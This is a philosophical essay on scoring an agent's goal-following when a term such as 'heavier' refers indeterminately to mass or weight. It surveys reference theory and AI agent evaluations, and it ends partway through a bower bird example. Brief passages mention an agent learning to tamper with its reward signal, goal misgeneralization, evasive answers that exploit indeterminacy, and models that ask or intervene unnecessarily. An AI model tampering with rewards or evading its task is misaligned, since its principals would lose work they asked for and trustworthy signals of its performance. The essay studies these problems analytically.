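# Scoring goal-following when a term's reference is indeterminate or only partial

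## The scoring problem and a worked case

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or quantity it picks out (its referent). For example, "the Moon" refers to a particular body of rock, and "gold" refers to a metal. A goal stated in words depends on this relation. Suppose a person or body (the principal) tells an agent, which can be an employee, a public office or a piece of software, to deliver the gold. The agent succeeds only if gold arrives, so anyone scoring the agent's work has to know what "gold" picks out.

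Sometimes two or more referents fit the way people have used a word about equally well, and no fact settles which one it refers to. The word then has indeterminate reference, and the referents that fit it no worse than their rivals are its candidates. An agent whose goal contains such a word still has to act, and its principal may still want to know how well it did. There is no settled theory of how to score the agent, but the philosophy of vagueness, decision theory and the study of how to score predictions contain material for one.

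Courts face a similar problem. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, retell a nineteenth-century case from New York in which the inspector of fish oil claimed $75 for gauging, inspecting and branding three casks of whale oil. The defendant, a fisherman, objected that whales are mammals. In ordinary speech, "fish" meant sea creatures, including whales, while scientists used the word more narrowly. The court had to choose a meaning because the money was either due or not, so it followed ordinary speech and ruled for the inspector.

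### Goals that outlive their model

People often discover that a word covers two things because they have learned more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named the resulting problem for artificial agents an ontological crisis. These agents predict the results of their actions with a model of their surroundings, or ontology, which consists of a set of states that the world can be in and rules for how one state leads to another. The goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the model. A programmer can write this function by hand for a model they understand. When the agent later learns more and replaces the model with a better one, the utility function still takes states of the old model as its inputs. If the new model contains no such states, the goal is mathematically undefined, and the agent cannot plan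 until a person or procedure repairs it.

De Blanc describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent knows more than before but can no longer tell which states are good.

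One way around this problem is to define the goal over the agent's inputs alone, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever model the agent uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal in its input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the room, not the signal, and an agent may learn to tamper with the signal.

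The alternative is to translate between the old and new models. Suppose *U* is the utility function on the old model and φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. Applying φ and then *U* gives a utility function on the new model. De Blanc chose φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model could predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end, then learns that there are five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search mapped the new right end to the old right end, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. It mapped the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each.

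If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5, so standing in the middle would count as half a success. But the 0.5 comes from the geometry of the two models, and a programmer who wanted the second cell might not agree to it. Even the goal of standing at the right end has more than one possible reading. De Blanc allows, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected and the last cell in the old model was also the fourth.

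Most people would say the last cell is the better successor, and many ontological crises probably resolve just as easily. Scoring is hard when a crisis leaves several successors and no reason to prefer one over the others.

### The two crates

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field asks what people before Newton referred to when they called one thing "heavier than" another. Mass is a body's resistance to being accelerated, and it is the same on the Moon as on Earth. Weight is the force of gravity on the body, which is about a sixth as strong on the Moon. People before Newton did not distinguish the two. They talked almost entirely about objects on the Earth's surface, where a body with more mass almost always weighs more. Some of their remarks may fit mass better, but others of about equal importance fit weight better.

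Field finds it hard to believe that "heavier than" referred to nothing before Newton distinguished mass from weight, because then nobody before Newton ever spoke truly in calling one thing heavier than another. No third relation fits the term better than having more mass or having more weight, and Field concludes that it "sort of stood for" each of the two. This idea goes back to Field's 1973 theory, on which, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, such terms partially refer to both candidates. An object with both more mass and more weight than another is heavier, but the term becomes a problem when an object on the Moon has more mass and less weight than an object on Earth. Even after Newton, Einstein in effect found that "more massive than" also covered two relations, one concerning rest mass and the other concerning momentum per unit of velocity. Since later discoveries can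 expose new ambiguities like this, an agent that postpones its work until its vocabulary is final may never start.

Some philosophers hold that even here an unknown fact determines what the word referred to. On their view, the scoring problem is only that we don't know that fact.

A freight firm has a standing instruction, "ship the heavier crate", but nobody at the firm has ever distinguished mass from weight. The agent that carries out the instruction must choose between crate A, which has a mass of 300 kilograms and is on the Moon, and crate B, which has a mass of 100 kilograms and is on Earth. Crate A weighs about 490 newtons and crate B about 980, so A has more mass but B has more weight. The agent knows all of this, but nothing in the firm's records, habits or purposes favours mass or weight as the meaning of "heavier".

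The example depends mostly on the last sentence. In a real firm, somebody who wanted the heavier crate would usually have a reason, such as clearing an overloaded floor, and that reason would make clear that they meant weight. A term's reference is genuinely indeterminate only if it is still unsettled after all such reasons are considered, which is surely rarer than an instruction being vague in the ordinary way.

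A satisfaction score rates from 0 to 1 how well an action meets the goal, given one candidate referent for the term. The scores below are assumed for illustration.

| What the agent does | Score on mass | Score on weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ships A | 1 | 0 |
| Ships B | 0 | 1 |
| Ships both crates | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alternates between A and B over ten identical orders (average per order) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
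| Ships neither | 0 | 0 |
| Says "one of the two is heavier" and ships nothing | 0 (the statement is true) | 0 (the statement is true) |
| Asks first, then ships accordingly | 0.9 if the principal adopts mass | 0.9 if the principal adopts weight |

Shipping A or shipping B is a commitment, because the agent acts wholly on one candidate. Shipping both is a hedge, a single action or answer that does fairly well on several candidates. On either candidate, the firm gets the crate it ordered plus one it did not, and the penalty for the waste is 0.3. Alternating is a split. The agent acts on mass in five of the ten orders and on weight in the other five, so it gets half of the orders right on either candidate.

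A clarification request asks the principal which candidate to act on. Here it carries a penalty of 0.1 for the delay and bother. No correct answer exists beforehand, so the principal's reply is a decision, and the opposite decision would have been just as faithful to the original order. Unlike the figures in the other rows, the two in the bottom row therefore belong to two different futures, and the agent ships only one crate in each.

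Evasion is using the indeterminacy as an excuse to do or say less than every candidate would require. Whether "heavier" refers to mass or weight, the agent has to ship a crate, so an agent that ships neither and blames the indeterminacy scores zero on both candidates. An agent that ships neither because the rocket failed gets the same scores without evading, so identifying an evasion also requires knowing the agent's reason. Evasion in speech is harder to identify because the statement can be true. "One of the two is heavier" is true on both candidates, and the speaker can defend it against any challenge. But it is useless to somebody waiting for a crate, and on either candidate the speaker could have said which crate was heavier.

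These numbers are somewhat suspect for two reasons. First, they put mass and weight on a common scale, so a full success on one counts as much as a full success on the other. Second, the hedge of shipping both looks attractive largely because of the penalty chosen for waste. If that penalty were above 0.5, shipping both would do worse than alternating.

### Scoring in two steps

A scoring rule for such cases scores the action on each candidate, then combines those scores into one verdict. The table completes the first step. Two assessors could accept every score in it and still disagree about whether shipping both was better than shipping A, because they combine the scores differently.

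List and colleagues describe the same structure for truth. They start from several "perspectives", each of which assigns an ordinary truth value to every sentence, and study functions that combine these into a single overall assignment. Their example has three perspectives and two sentences. The first sentence is true on perspectives 1 and 2, and the second is true on 1 and 3, so their conjunction is true only on 1. Different functions give different results from these same inputs. Majority voting makes each sentence true but their conjunction false, which is incoherent. If perspective 1 is the dictator, both sentences and their conjunction are true. Supervaluationism, which requires every perspective to assign the same value, leaves all three neither true nor false. Subvaluationism, for which one perspective is enough, makes all three both true and false.

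Satisfaction scores come in degrees, so the scores in the crate case can be combined in more ways than truth values can. Supervaluationist rules count only what holds on every candidate. Partial-reference rules give credit in proportion to each candidate's weight, meaning how much that candidate counts (not the physical weight of crate B). Distributional rules compare the spread of the agent's behaviour with a spread of interpretations. Disputes about how to combine scores are peculiar to indeterminate reference, whereas disputes about the scoring on each candidate, such as how bad it is to send a crate that nobody ordered, also arise when every word is clear.

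A few comparisons don't require combining scores across candidates. Shipping both scores 0.2 higher than alternating on both mass and weight. Anyone who still prefers alternating has to accept that an action can be worse on every candidate but better overall, which is strange, though people do defend policies of taking turns.

The two steps are not completely separate either. A clarification request changes which candidates remain, and so changes the figures to be combined. For a split, the scorer has to decide whether to score each order or the run of ten as a whole, because each order on its own is a commitment.

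### What existing evaluations score

A brief search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no evaluation that scores agents on a goal whose key word is truly indeterminate. The search did not cover forums or company reports, so one may exist. Many evaluations test AI agents on unclear instructions, but most assume a hidden correct referent.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It uses 48 computer tasks, each in seven versions, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the constraints made ambiguous or left out. It marks all seven against the intended task, so agents lose marks for breaking requirements they had not been told about. Over 20,160 runs, unclear or missing constraints lowered the rate at which agents respected those constraints by 73 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which they finished the work by only about 2. This is a good measure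 of the damage that poor instructions do. Applying the method to the crates, though, would require recording either "mass" or "weight" as the intended meaning, which would remove one column of the table.

Other work also assumes that an intended reading exists. *InteractComp* (2025) tests search agents on ambiguous queries whose true intent the agent can uncover by asking. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that instructions may allow several valid readings while the evaluator expects a more specific outcome, so some reasonable strategies fail. It used the marking script to help rewrite the instructions. This makes the test fairer by clarifying what was intended, which is impossible when no intended reading exists.

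*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its tasks leave open one person's preference between two options, or the objective that a group is pursuing. For each admissible way of filling the gap, a solver works out which actions are acceptable. If some action is acceptable in all cases, the model should take it. If every case has acceptable actions but no action is acceptable in all of them, the model should ask. To decide between acting and asking, the solver needs to know only the set of possibilities, not which one is real, so the rule would also work for indeterminate words. In the crates case, the rule gives "ask", because only the best action on each candidate counts as acceptable, and a hedge worth 0.7 is best on neither. The tasks still concern gaps in knowledge, however, and a sample prompt describes an unspecified order as "missing information, not a tie".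 The models typically erred by intervening unnecessarily. Of 321 wrong or unreadable decisions by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, 303 came on tasks where it should have just acted.

A smaller test makes almost no use of a hidden referent. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, mention a helicopter, an owl and a drum to a language model and then ask, "Why can it fly?" They treat "it" as applying equally to the helicopter and the owl. A request for clarification always counts as correct. A tentative answer counts if it names at least one of the things mentioned, and an unqualified answer counts only if it covers both the helicopter and the owl. This rule can score responses to a word with two candidate referents, but it applies to talk, where covering the second candidate takes a few more words rather than a second shipment. It also gives full marks to a model that always asks for clarification.

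Tests of verdicts on sentences can also do without a hidden answer. In an example from *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026), three of five patients improve after taking a drug. The correct label for both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" is "Neither", even though the model has all the facts. Seven small open models, given no special guidance, labelled both sentences correctly in only 5 percent of scenarios on average. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) poses questions about preferences whose answers don't follow from what the model has been told. It marks a definite reply wrong even when the model states the assumption behind it. Both rules suit a quiz, but an agent with two crates in front of it can't respond with a label, and the closest it can come to answering "neither"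 is to ship neither crate.

Indeterminacy also affects the marking, whether people or AI systems do it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied AI judges on items where more than one rating is reasonable, such as whether a comment is toxic. The usual practice is to make each human rater pick one option and treat the aggregate as the truth. In their study, the judge selected this way performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by taking into account every rating a person would find reasonable. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, ask what people lose when a model settles the meaning of a term that has no single clearly correct sense. For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for depictions of "sex acts". The paper sorts the harms into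 types but does not propose a score.

In an older experiment, an agent learned its goal through training rather than from words, and the goal had two candidate meanings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The rewards fit "yellow thing" and "line" equally well. When they then put the agent in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem about 89 percent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning competent pursuit of the wrong goal, provided the agent was supposed to collect lines. Without that condition, the experiment shows how often the agent followed colour but gives no basis for scoring that choice as right or wrong.

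## Indeterminate, partial and merely unknown reference

Scores for unclear goals often depend on an assumption about what the goal was, as the verdict on the maze agent did. A word that seems to have no single referent may have none, or it may have one that fits it badly, one that nobody can identify, or one that the principal had in mind but never mentioned. The same shipment can deserve a different score in each case.

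### Divided reference

The crates are a case of divided reference, in which a word refers partly to each of several candidates and fully to none. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) was the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it.

Its candidates are the two quantities that special relativity separated. A body's rest mass, or proper mass, is the same however the body moves. Its relativistic mass, which is its momentum divided by its velocity, grows with speed. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms when it moves at 60 percent of the speed of light.

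Newtonians believed that momentum equals mass times velocity and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. Relativistic mass satisfies the first belief but not the second, and rest mass satisfies the second but not the first. We could say that "mass" meant one of these quantities all along only by treating the belief it violates as minor, and neither belief was minor in Newtonian physics. Field concludes that there is no fact about which quantity the word referred to, and that it partially referred to both.

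A sentence is determinately true if it is true whichever candidate the word refers to, and determinately false if it is false whichever candidate the word refers to. Otherwise it has no determinate truth value. Supertruth extends this idea from one word to a whole language. A Newtonian who said that a 2-kilogram body at rest has more mass than the flying body would have said something determinately true, since 2 is more than both 1 and 1.25. The same remark about a 1.1-kilogram body at rest would have been neither determinately true nor determinately false.

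The same rule covers "heavier", which is why *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* counts an object with both more mass and more weight than another as determinately heavier. Suppose the freight firm also owns crate C, which has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and is on the Moon, where it weighs about 1,630 newtons. C has more mass and more weight than crate B. If the firm orders the heavier of B and C and the agent ships B, the agent has failed, and indeterminacy is no defence. Whether a crate on the Moon is heavier than B is indeterminate only if the crate's mass is between 100 and 600 kilograms.

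The choice of referent for one word can also constrain the choice for another. Suppose the firm wants the heavier crate in Paris and the lighter one in Rome. The agent may go by mass and send A to Paris and B to Rome, or go by weight and do the reverse. It can't read "heavier" as more mass and "lighter" as less weight, because then A would have to go to both cities. The firm's practice determines that both words concern the same quantity, but not which quantity that is.

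A word has divided reference if two candidates still fit it equally well after we take into account every fact about how and why people use it. Field takes a clear example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. An isolated community works out the theory of complex numbers and writes "/" and "\\" for the two square roots of −1, which the rest of us call *i* and −*i*. Nothing in the community's mathematics could favour translating "/" as *i* rather than −*i*, because swapping *i* and −*i* throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth value the same. It is hard even to say what kind of hidden fact could decide between them.

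Simply asking the firm whether "heavier" in its order stands for being heavier is a useless test. The firm will say yes, and on Field's account the answer is true whichever candidate "heavier" refers to. We learn the phrase "stands for" partly by accepting every sentence of that form about our own words, so its reference shifts together with that of "heavier". A useful question must use words that distinguish the candidates, such as "more mass or more weight?"

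### Imperfect fit

Reference can also be partial when the only serious candidate doesn't quite match what people believe about it. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave a method for finding what the new terms in a scientific theory name. He writes the theory as one long sentence and replaces each new term with a variable, but leaves the words that people already understood. The result is a description with gaps, and any list of things that fits the gaps, in order, is a realisation of the theory.

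If the theory has exactly one realisation, its terms name the things in that realisation. If nothing comes near to realising it, its terms name nothing, as Lewis says of phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. If the theory is slightly wrong but has one near-realisation, Lewis is inclined to say that its terms name the things in that near-realisation, provided it comes near enough. To handle this case formally, we can find a slightly weaker theory that the near-realisation fits exactly, and treat that theory as the one that gave the terms their meaning.

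Suppose both crates are on Earth, A is heavier on any reading of "heavier", and the order says "ship the heavier crate, the red one". A is orange and B is green. Most people would ship A without hesitating. The test is to set aside the principal's false beliefs about the referent and see whether one candidate still fits much better than the others.

Lewis is much stricter when several things fit equally well. He rejects letting the terms name the members of an arbitrarily chosen realisation, because we seem to understand the terms of a true theory without choosing one. Scientists can reasonably hope that only one realisation exists, so a theory with several has failed, and its terms name nothing.

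Under this rule, Newton's "mass" named nothing, because no quantity exactly realises Newtonian mechanics, two come near, and a theory weak enough to fit both has two realisations. "Heavier" seems to name nothing either, in which case the firm's order was never about any crate and the agent can neither follow it nor break it. But Lewis's argument relies on the hope of a unique realisation, and he concedes that if multiple realisation were unavoidable, we could not reasonably dismiss such theories. A scientist who discovers two realisations can strengthen the theory, but an agent with a standing order and two crates can't strengthen the order on its own, so the case for the strict rule is much weaker here.

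### How often the looseness matters

Few words have exact definitions, but Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that this doesn't mean nearly every goal has a divided or doubtful referent. Some of people's beliefs about atoms clearly help to define the word, such as the belief that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemistry can separate. Others clearly don't. For a third group, perhaps including the belief that atoms have nuclei, nothing decides whether they belong to the definition.

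This makes the definition imprecise, but the referent can still be determinate. Only one kind of thing satisfies the core beliefs, and that kind also has nuclei, so "atom" refers to the same particles whether or not we include nuclei in the definition. In general, the imprecision doesn't affect what a term refers to when exactly one thing satisfies the core beliefs and that thing also satisfies the doubtful ones.

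Papineau describes two ways a term can fail to have a determinate reference. First, the core beliefs may be too weak to single anything out. Several kinds of DNA segment meet the undisputed criteria for "gene", and Papineau, like Field, puts "mass" in this group. Second, the doubtful beliefs may turn out to be false of the only thing that fits the core. People once took a straight line to be the shortest path between two points and also to obey Euclid's geometry. In physical space the shortest paths don't obey it, so nothing settled whether there were no straight lines or only non-Euclidean ones. In this second case the fit is imperfect, and it is unsettled what counts as "near enough".

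Papineau proposes tightening the definition once the problem appears, but doubts that anything makes one way of tightening it right. Scientists discovered that neither heat nor electricity was a fluid, yet they dropped the word "caloric" (the name for the supposed fluid of heat) and kept "electricity", perhaps because some wanted to appear to break with earlier scientists and others to continue their work.

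Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how close together the possible referents are. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Likewise, a partly mistaken description can keep its referent if no other possible referent is close by. Norton argues that "mass" kept its referent from Newton to Einstein for this reason. The two theories assign the Moon practically the same mass at low speeds, where both apply.

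Norton is answering the historian Thomas Kuhn, not Field, but if the argument works, Field's main example is not a case of divided reference. I don't think it works for "mass". Rest mass and relativistic mass both agree with Newton's figures at low speeds, so that agreement can't determine which one the term referred to. The argument does show how little the division mattered in practice. For a body moving at the Earth's orbital speed, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion.

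The same is true of the crates while they stay on Earth. Gravity varies by about half a percent between the equator and the poles, so ranking two crates by mass and by weight can give different results only if the crates are very closely matched, which might not happen to a freight firm for centuries.

Indeterminate reference, however, causes problems more easily for goals than for descriptions of the world. Papineau grants that it may be indeterminate whether particles just like atoms but without nuclei would count as atoms, and he considers this unimportant to science because no such particles exist. A goal ranks outcomes that don't exist yet, including some the agent could bring about. If somebody orders an agent to make as many atoms as possible and it finds a way to make the particles without nuclei, it matters whether they count as atoms. An agent that can do new things, or do old things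 in new places, will meet more indeterminacy than the people who gave it the goal did.

### Unknown and unconveyed reference

Epistemicism is the view that an unknown fact settles what even a word like "heavier" refers to. Its best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, and Field sets out a short argument of Williamson's that seems to prove the point for any question. Applied to the crates, the argument runs as follows.

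1. Either A is the heavier crate or it isn't.
2. If A is the heavier crate, then it is a determinate fact that it is.
3. If A is not the heavier crate, then it is a determinate fact that it isn't.
4. So there is a determinate fact about whether A is the heavier crate.

Field finds the conclusion "beyond belief". The same argument would prove that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better. Epistemicism also blurs a distinction that science needs, between questions we can't answer and questions that have no answer. We may never know the details deep inside a black hole, but there are facts about them that we could get wrong. There doesn't seem to be any such fact about whether "heavier" meant mass or weight.

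Epistemicists sometimes reply that only physics keeps us from knowing about the black hole, whereas knowing the answer in a vague case is impossible in principle. Field answers that they can't consistently say this, because if there really is a fact about what "heavier" meant, our failure to detect it is just a shortcoming in our faculties, like a kind of blindness.

If the conclusion is wrong, one of the steps must be too. Field accepts the first step but rejects the move from "A is heavier" to "it is a determinate fact that A is heavier", arguing that the second statement is stronger. The drawback, which Field admits, is that nobody has defined "determinate" without circularity. Field compares it to "not", which we understand well enough without a definition.

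The usual theory on Field's side of the dispute identifies truth with supertruth. Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, objects that this theory invalidates ordinary rules of inference, including argument by cases, which mathematicians routinely use. Williamson adds that a variant of the theory, on which every sentence is either true or false, is very hard to distinguish from epistemicism.

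Only a thought experiment can distinguish divided reference from a referent that nobody can know. Field and Williamson could agree on everything in the firm's archive and every reading of its scales, and still disagree about which of the two this is. The test is whether a being who knew every fact would also know which crate the order referred to. The reference is merely unknown if the being would know, and divided if there is no such fact to know.

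Much more often, a term has a definite referent that the instruction fails to convey. The dispatcher wanted to clear an overloaded floor, meant "the crate that weighs more", and wrote "heavier". There is a right answer, and at least one person knows it. Most evaluations of AI agents on unclear instructions assume this is the case.

Papineau suggests finding out which beliefs define a term by asking speakers what they would say if those beliefs proved false. Similarly, we can ask the dispatcher which crate they would have wanted had they known, when they wrote the order, that A had more mass and B more weight. "B, obviously, the floor was giving way" suggests an unconveyed referent, particularly if the floor really was giving way, while "I never thought about it" suggests a divided one. The test is fallible because people are good at finding reasons for a choice they have only just made.

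### Why the diagnosis comes before the score

The score for shipping crate A depends on which condition holds.

| Condition | The crates under that condition | Score for shipping A |
|---|---|---|
| Divided reference | Nothing favours mass or weight | 1 on mass and 0 on weight, with no fact to choose between them |
| Imperfect fit | Both crates are on Earth and A is heavier, but the order calls it red and it is orange | 1, or slightly less if the colour mattered |
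| Unknown reference | "Heavier" means one of the two, and nobody can find out which | Either 1 or 0, and nobody can find out which |
| Unconveyed reference | The dispatcher meant weight and didn't say so | 0 |

When the referent is unknown or unconveyed, the agent is uncertain about what the speaker meant, and the ordinary theory of decisions under uncertainty applies. Suppose the agent thinks the dispatcher is equally likely to have meant mass or weight. The expected score is then 0.5 for shipping A and 0.7 for shipping both crates. If the agent ships both and the dispatcher meant weight, shipping B alone would have scored 1, but the agent still chose well given what it knew. An assessor can record the result and the quality of the decision separately.

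When reference is divided, there is no such fact to be uncertain about. Field describes the difference by modelling an ideal agent's degrees of belief. For a question with a definite answer, these degrees of belief obey the usual laws of probability, so an agent with no idea what the dispatcher meant gives 0.5 each to "A is the heavier crate" and "B is the heavier crate". For a question that may have no answer, the degree of belief in a statement works like the probability that it is determinately true.

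Suppose the agent thinks it 70 percent likely that the reference is divided, 20 percent likely that "heavier" definitely meant mass and 10 percent likely that it definitely meant weight. Its degree of belief is then 0.2 that A is the heavier crate and 0.1 that B is. The remaining 0.7 is the degree to which it regards the question as indeterminate. It is still certain that one of the two is the heavier, because that is true whether "heavier" means mass or weight. If it becomes certain that the reference is divided, the 0.2 and the 0.1 both fall to zero.

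Field draws a practical conclusion from this, using an example from mathematics. The standard axioms of set theory don't settle how many real numbers there are. A mathematician who thinks the question has an answer will look for evidence of what it is. One who thinks it has none will regard talk of evidence as a mistake and consider each possible answer worth developing. There may be practical reasons to work with one answer, or with different answers for different purposes, but those reasons aren't evidence that any of them is true. Likewise, if crate A is cheaper to ship, that may be a reason to ship it, but it isn't evidence that "heavier" meant mass.

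I think this is right for an agent that already knows whether the reference is divided, but few agents do. In the crates example we stipulated that the firm's records favour neither reading. A real agent would have to check, and it might learn from an old memo that the order exists to spare the crane, which would settle the matter in favour of weight. So it makes sense to investigate whether the reference is divided, even if it makes no sense to keep asking which candidate is the real one after finding that it is. The agent can also sensibly predict what the principal will say if asked, but that prediction is about a future decision and gives no information about what the order meant before.

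An epistemicist will not accept even this much, and will object that if everyone agrees one of the two crates is heavier, it can't be a mistake to wonder which. Field concedes that calling it a mistake sounds odd, and that merely declaring such wondering misguided would be "feeble". The model of belief is meant to remove the oddity by showing how an agent can be certain that one of two things holds without dividing its confidence between them. The model does show that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't rule out the epistemicist's view that the agent has given up on a real question.

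The dispute changes little for the agent, because both sides think that more searching will find nothing once the records are exhausted. It matters more to the assessor. An assessor who accepts epistemicism believes that shipping A earned a definite mark and can treat the 0.5 as a best estimate of it. If the reference is divided, there is no such mark to estimate. The assessor may still want to average the scores for mass and weight, but will need another reason to do so.

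## Supervaluationist scoring: counting what holds on every candidate

An assessor who has no reason to average the scores for mass and weight can still check whether the two scores agree. If an action meets the goal whether "heavier" means more mass or more weight, it doesn't matter that nothing settles which it means. Supervaluationism develops this idea into a theory of truth, which suggests several rules for scoring an agent.

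### Sharpenings and supertruth

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) is the classic statement of the theory. On this view, vagueness is a deficiency of meaning. Suppose we introduce the word "nice" by saying that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. This leaves open whether 14 is nice, and studying 14 more closely won't settle it.

To find out whether a sentence is true, we first list the sharpenings of the language, each of which gives every indeterminate word one of its candidates. Roberts, in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, sets three conditions on a sharpening. It must apply a word to all its clear cases, it must not apply the word to any clear non-case, and it must not apply the word to one thing while withholding it from another that clearly fits better.

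These conditions leave the freight firm with two candidates for "heavier", mass and weight. They exclude density, even though people say that lead is heavier than wood. A 1,000-kilogram crate of wood is clearly heavier than a 100-kilogram crate of lead standing next to it, and ranking the crates by density would reverse that.

Next, we evaluate the sentence on each sharpening. Every word is now precise, so ordinary logic applies and the sentence is either true or false. We then compare the results, much as Field does for a single word. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every sharpening, superfalse if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Traditional supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, so for them a sentence that is neither supertrue nor superfalse has no truth value.

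| Sentence | On mass | On weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is heavier than B | True | False | Neither |
| B is heavier than A | False | True | Neither |
| A is heavier than B, or B is heavier than A | True | True | Supertrue |
| A is heavier than B, and B is heavier than A | False | False | Superfalse |

The "or" sentence is supertrue even though neither half is, because its first half is true if the term refers to mass and its second half is true if the term refers to weight.

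Fine uses a blob of colour on the border between pink and red to show why we can't treat "indefinite" as a third truth value and calculate with it directly. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing is both. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" also joins two indefinite sentences, yet it is only indefinite. So the values of the parts don't determine the value of the whole. Fine calls a logical link between indefinite sentences a penumbral connection, after the penumbra of borderline cases around a word. "Heavier" and "lighter" have such a connection in the order about Paris and Rome, since both words must concern the same quantity.

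Penumbral connections matter to an assessor whenever an order has several parts. Suppose the firm tells its agent to load the heavier crate first and to write the heavier crate's number in the log. The agent loads A first and logs B. Loading A first was right only if "heavier" refers to mass, and logging B was right only if it refers to weight, so the agent disobeyed the order on either reading. An assessor who marks the two tasks separately will find each indeterminate and may wrongly conclude that the whole job was too. To avoid this mistake, the assessor has to score the whole order on each sharpening before combining the results.

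### Four rules for the crates

With a pass mark of 0.6 where one is needed, supervaluationism suggests four rules:

- Every-candidate rule: the agent succeeds if it scores at least 0.6 on every candidate, and otherwise fails.
- Some-candidate rule: the agent succeeds if it scores at least 0.6 on at least one candidate, and otherwise fails.
- Three-verdict rule: the agent succeeds if it passes on every candidate, fails if it passes on none, and otherwise receives the verdict "indeterminate".
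- Lowest-score rule: the agent receives the lowest of its scores across the candidates.

| What the agent does | Every candidate | Some candidate | Three verdicts | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships A | Failure | Success | Indeterminate | 0 |
| Ships B | Failure | Success | Indeterminate | 0 |
| Ships both crates | Success | Success | Success | 0.7 |
| Alternates (average over ten orders) | Failure | Failure | Failure | 0.5 |
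| Ships neither | Failure | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| Says "one of the two is heavier" and ships nothing | Failure | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| Asks first, then ships accordingly | Success | Success | Success | 0.9 |

Asking scores well because the principal's reply leaves only one candidate. These rules score what the agent does for the goal, so the agent that only says "one of the two is heavier" has done nothing that counts, even though its statement is a supertruth.

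Shipping both also succeeds under every rule. "The agent shipped the heavier crate" is then supertrue, even though it isn't supertrue of either crate that it was the heavier one. Roberts describes the same pattern with heaps. It is supertrue that some number of grains makes a heap while one grain fewer doesn't, but this isn't supertrue of any particular number.

But whether shipping both succeeds depends heavily on the pass mark. If the firm raised it to 0.8, shipping both would fall short on mass and on weight, so it would count as a failure under the three-verdict rule. Shipping A would still be indeterminate, so shipping both would now rank below it. The lowest-score rule avoids this jump because it has no pass mark, but it requires comparing a score on mass with a score on weight. The other three rules don't need that common scale, because the firm could set a separate pass mark for each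 candidate.

Another weakness of the lowest-score rule is that it gives 0 both to an agent that ships A and to one that ships neither, though shipping A is better on mass and no worse on weight. The assessor could fix this by comparing the next-lowest scores when two actions have the same lowest score. The every-candidate rule also fails to distinguish these two agents, but it provides no other scores for breaking the tie.

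Failure under the every-candidate rule means only that the agent didn't definitely succeed. Suppose an agent ships only A, and the assessor reports that it didn't ship the heavier crate. That report implies that B is the heavier crate, so the assessor has unintentionally chosen the weight candidate. The three-verdict rule is clearer because it keeps "failure" for actions that fall short on every candidate, but a verdict of "indeterminate" is little help to a manager who must either pay a bonus or withhold it.

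All four rules also depend on the list of candidates. Adding a candidate can lower the lowest score but never raise it, and can turn success into failure under the every-candidate rule, so a hostile assessor could fail almost any agent by finding one more candidate. Smith and Brogaard (2000) argue in *A Unified Theory of Truth and Reference* that context limits the list. In their example, "this glass is empty" is supertrue when a thirsty person says it after draining the glass, because the traces of water and soap on its walls don't matter to that person. The same sentence is superfalse when a hygiene inspector says it while examining the glass under a powerful microscope.

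If the drinker tells an agent to clear away the empty glasses, the agent should clear that one, and marking the agent by the inspector's standard would be unfair. So the assessor should take the candidates from the setting in which the principal gave the order. In the crates example, that setting rules out neither candidate.

### The bower bird

An example in *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) shows how much a score can depend on the theory of truth behind it. A bower bird loves blue things, and the value of an outcome is the number of blue objects in it. At the start there are N blue objects and no borderline ones. The bird can peck to the right, which creates one blue object, peck to the left, which creates two borderline blue objects, or do nothing.

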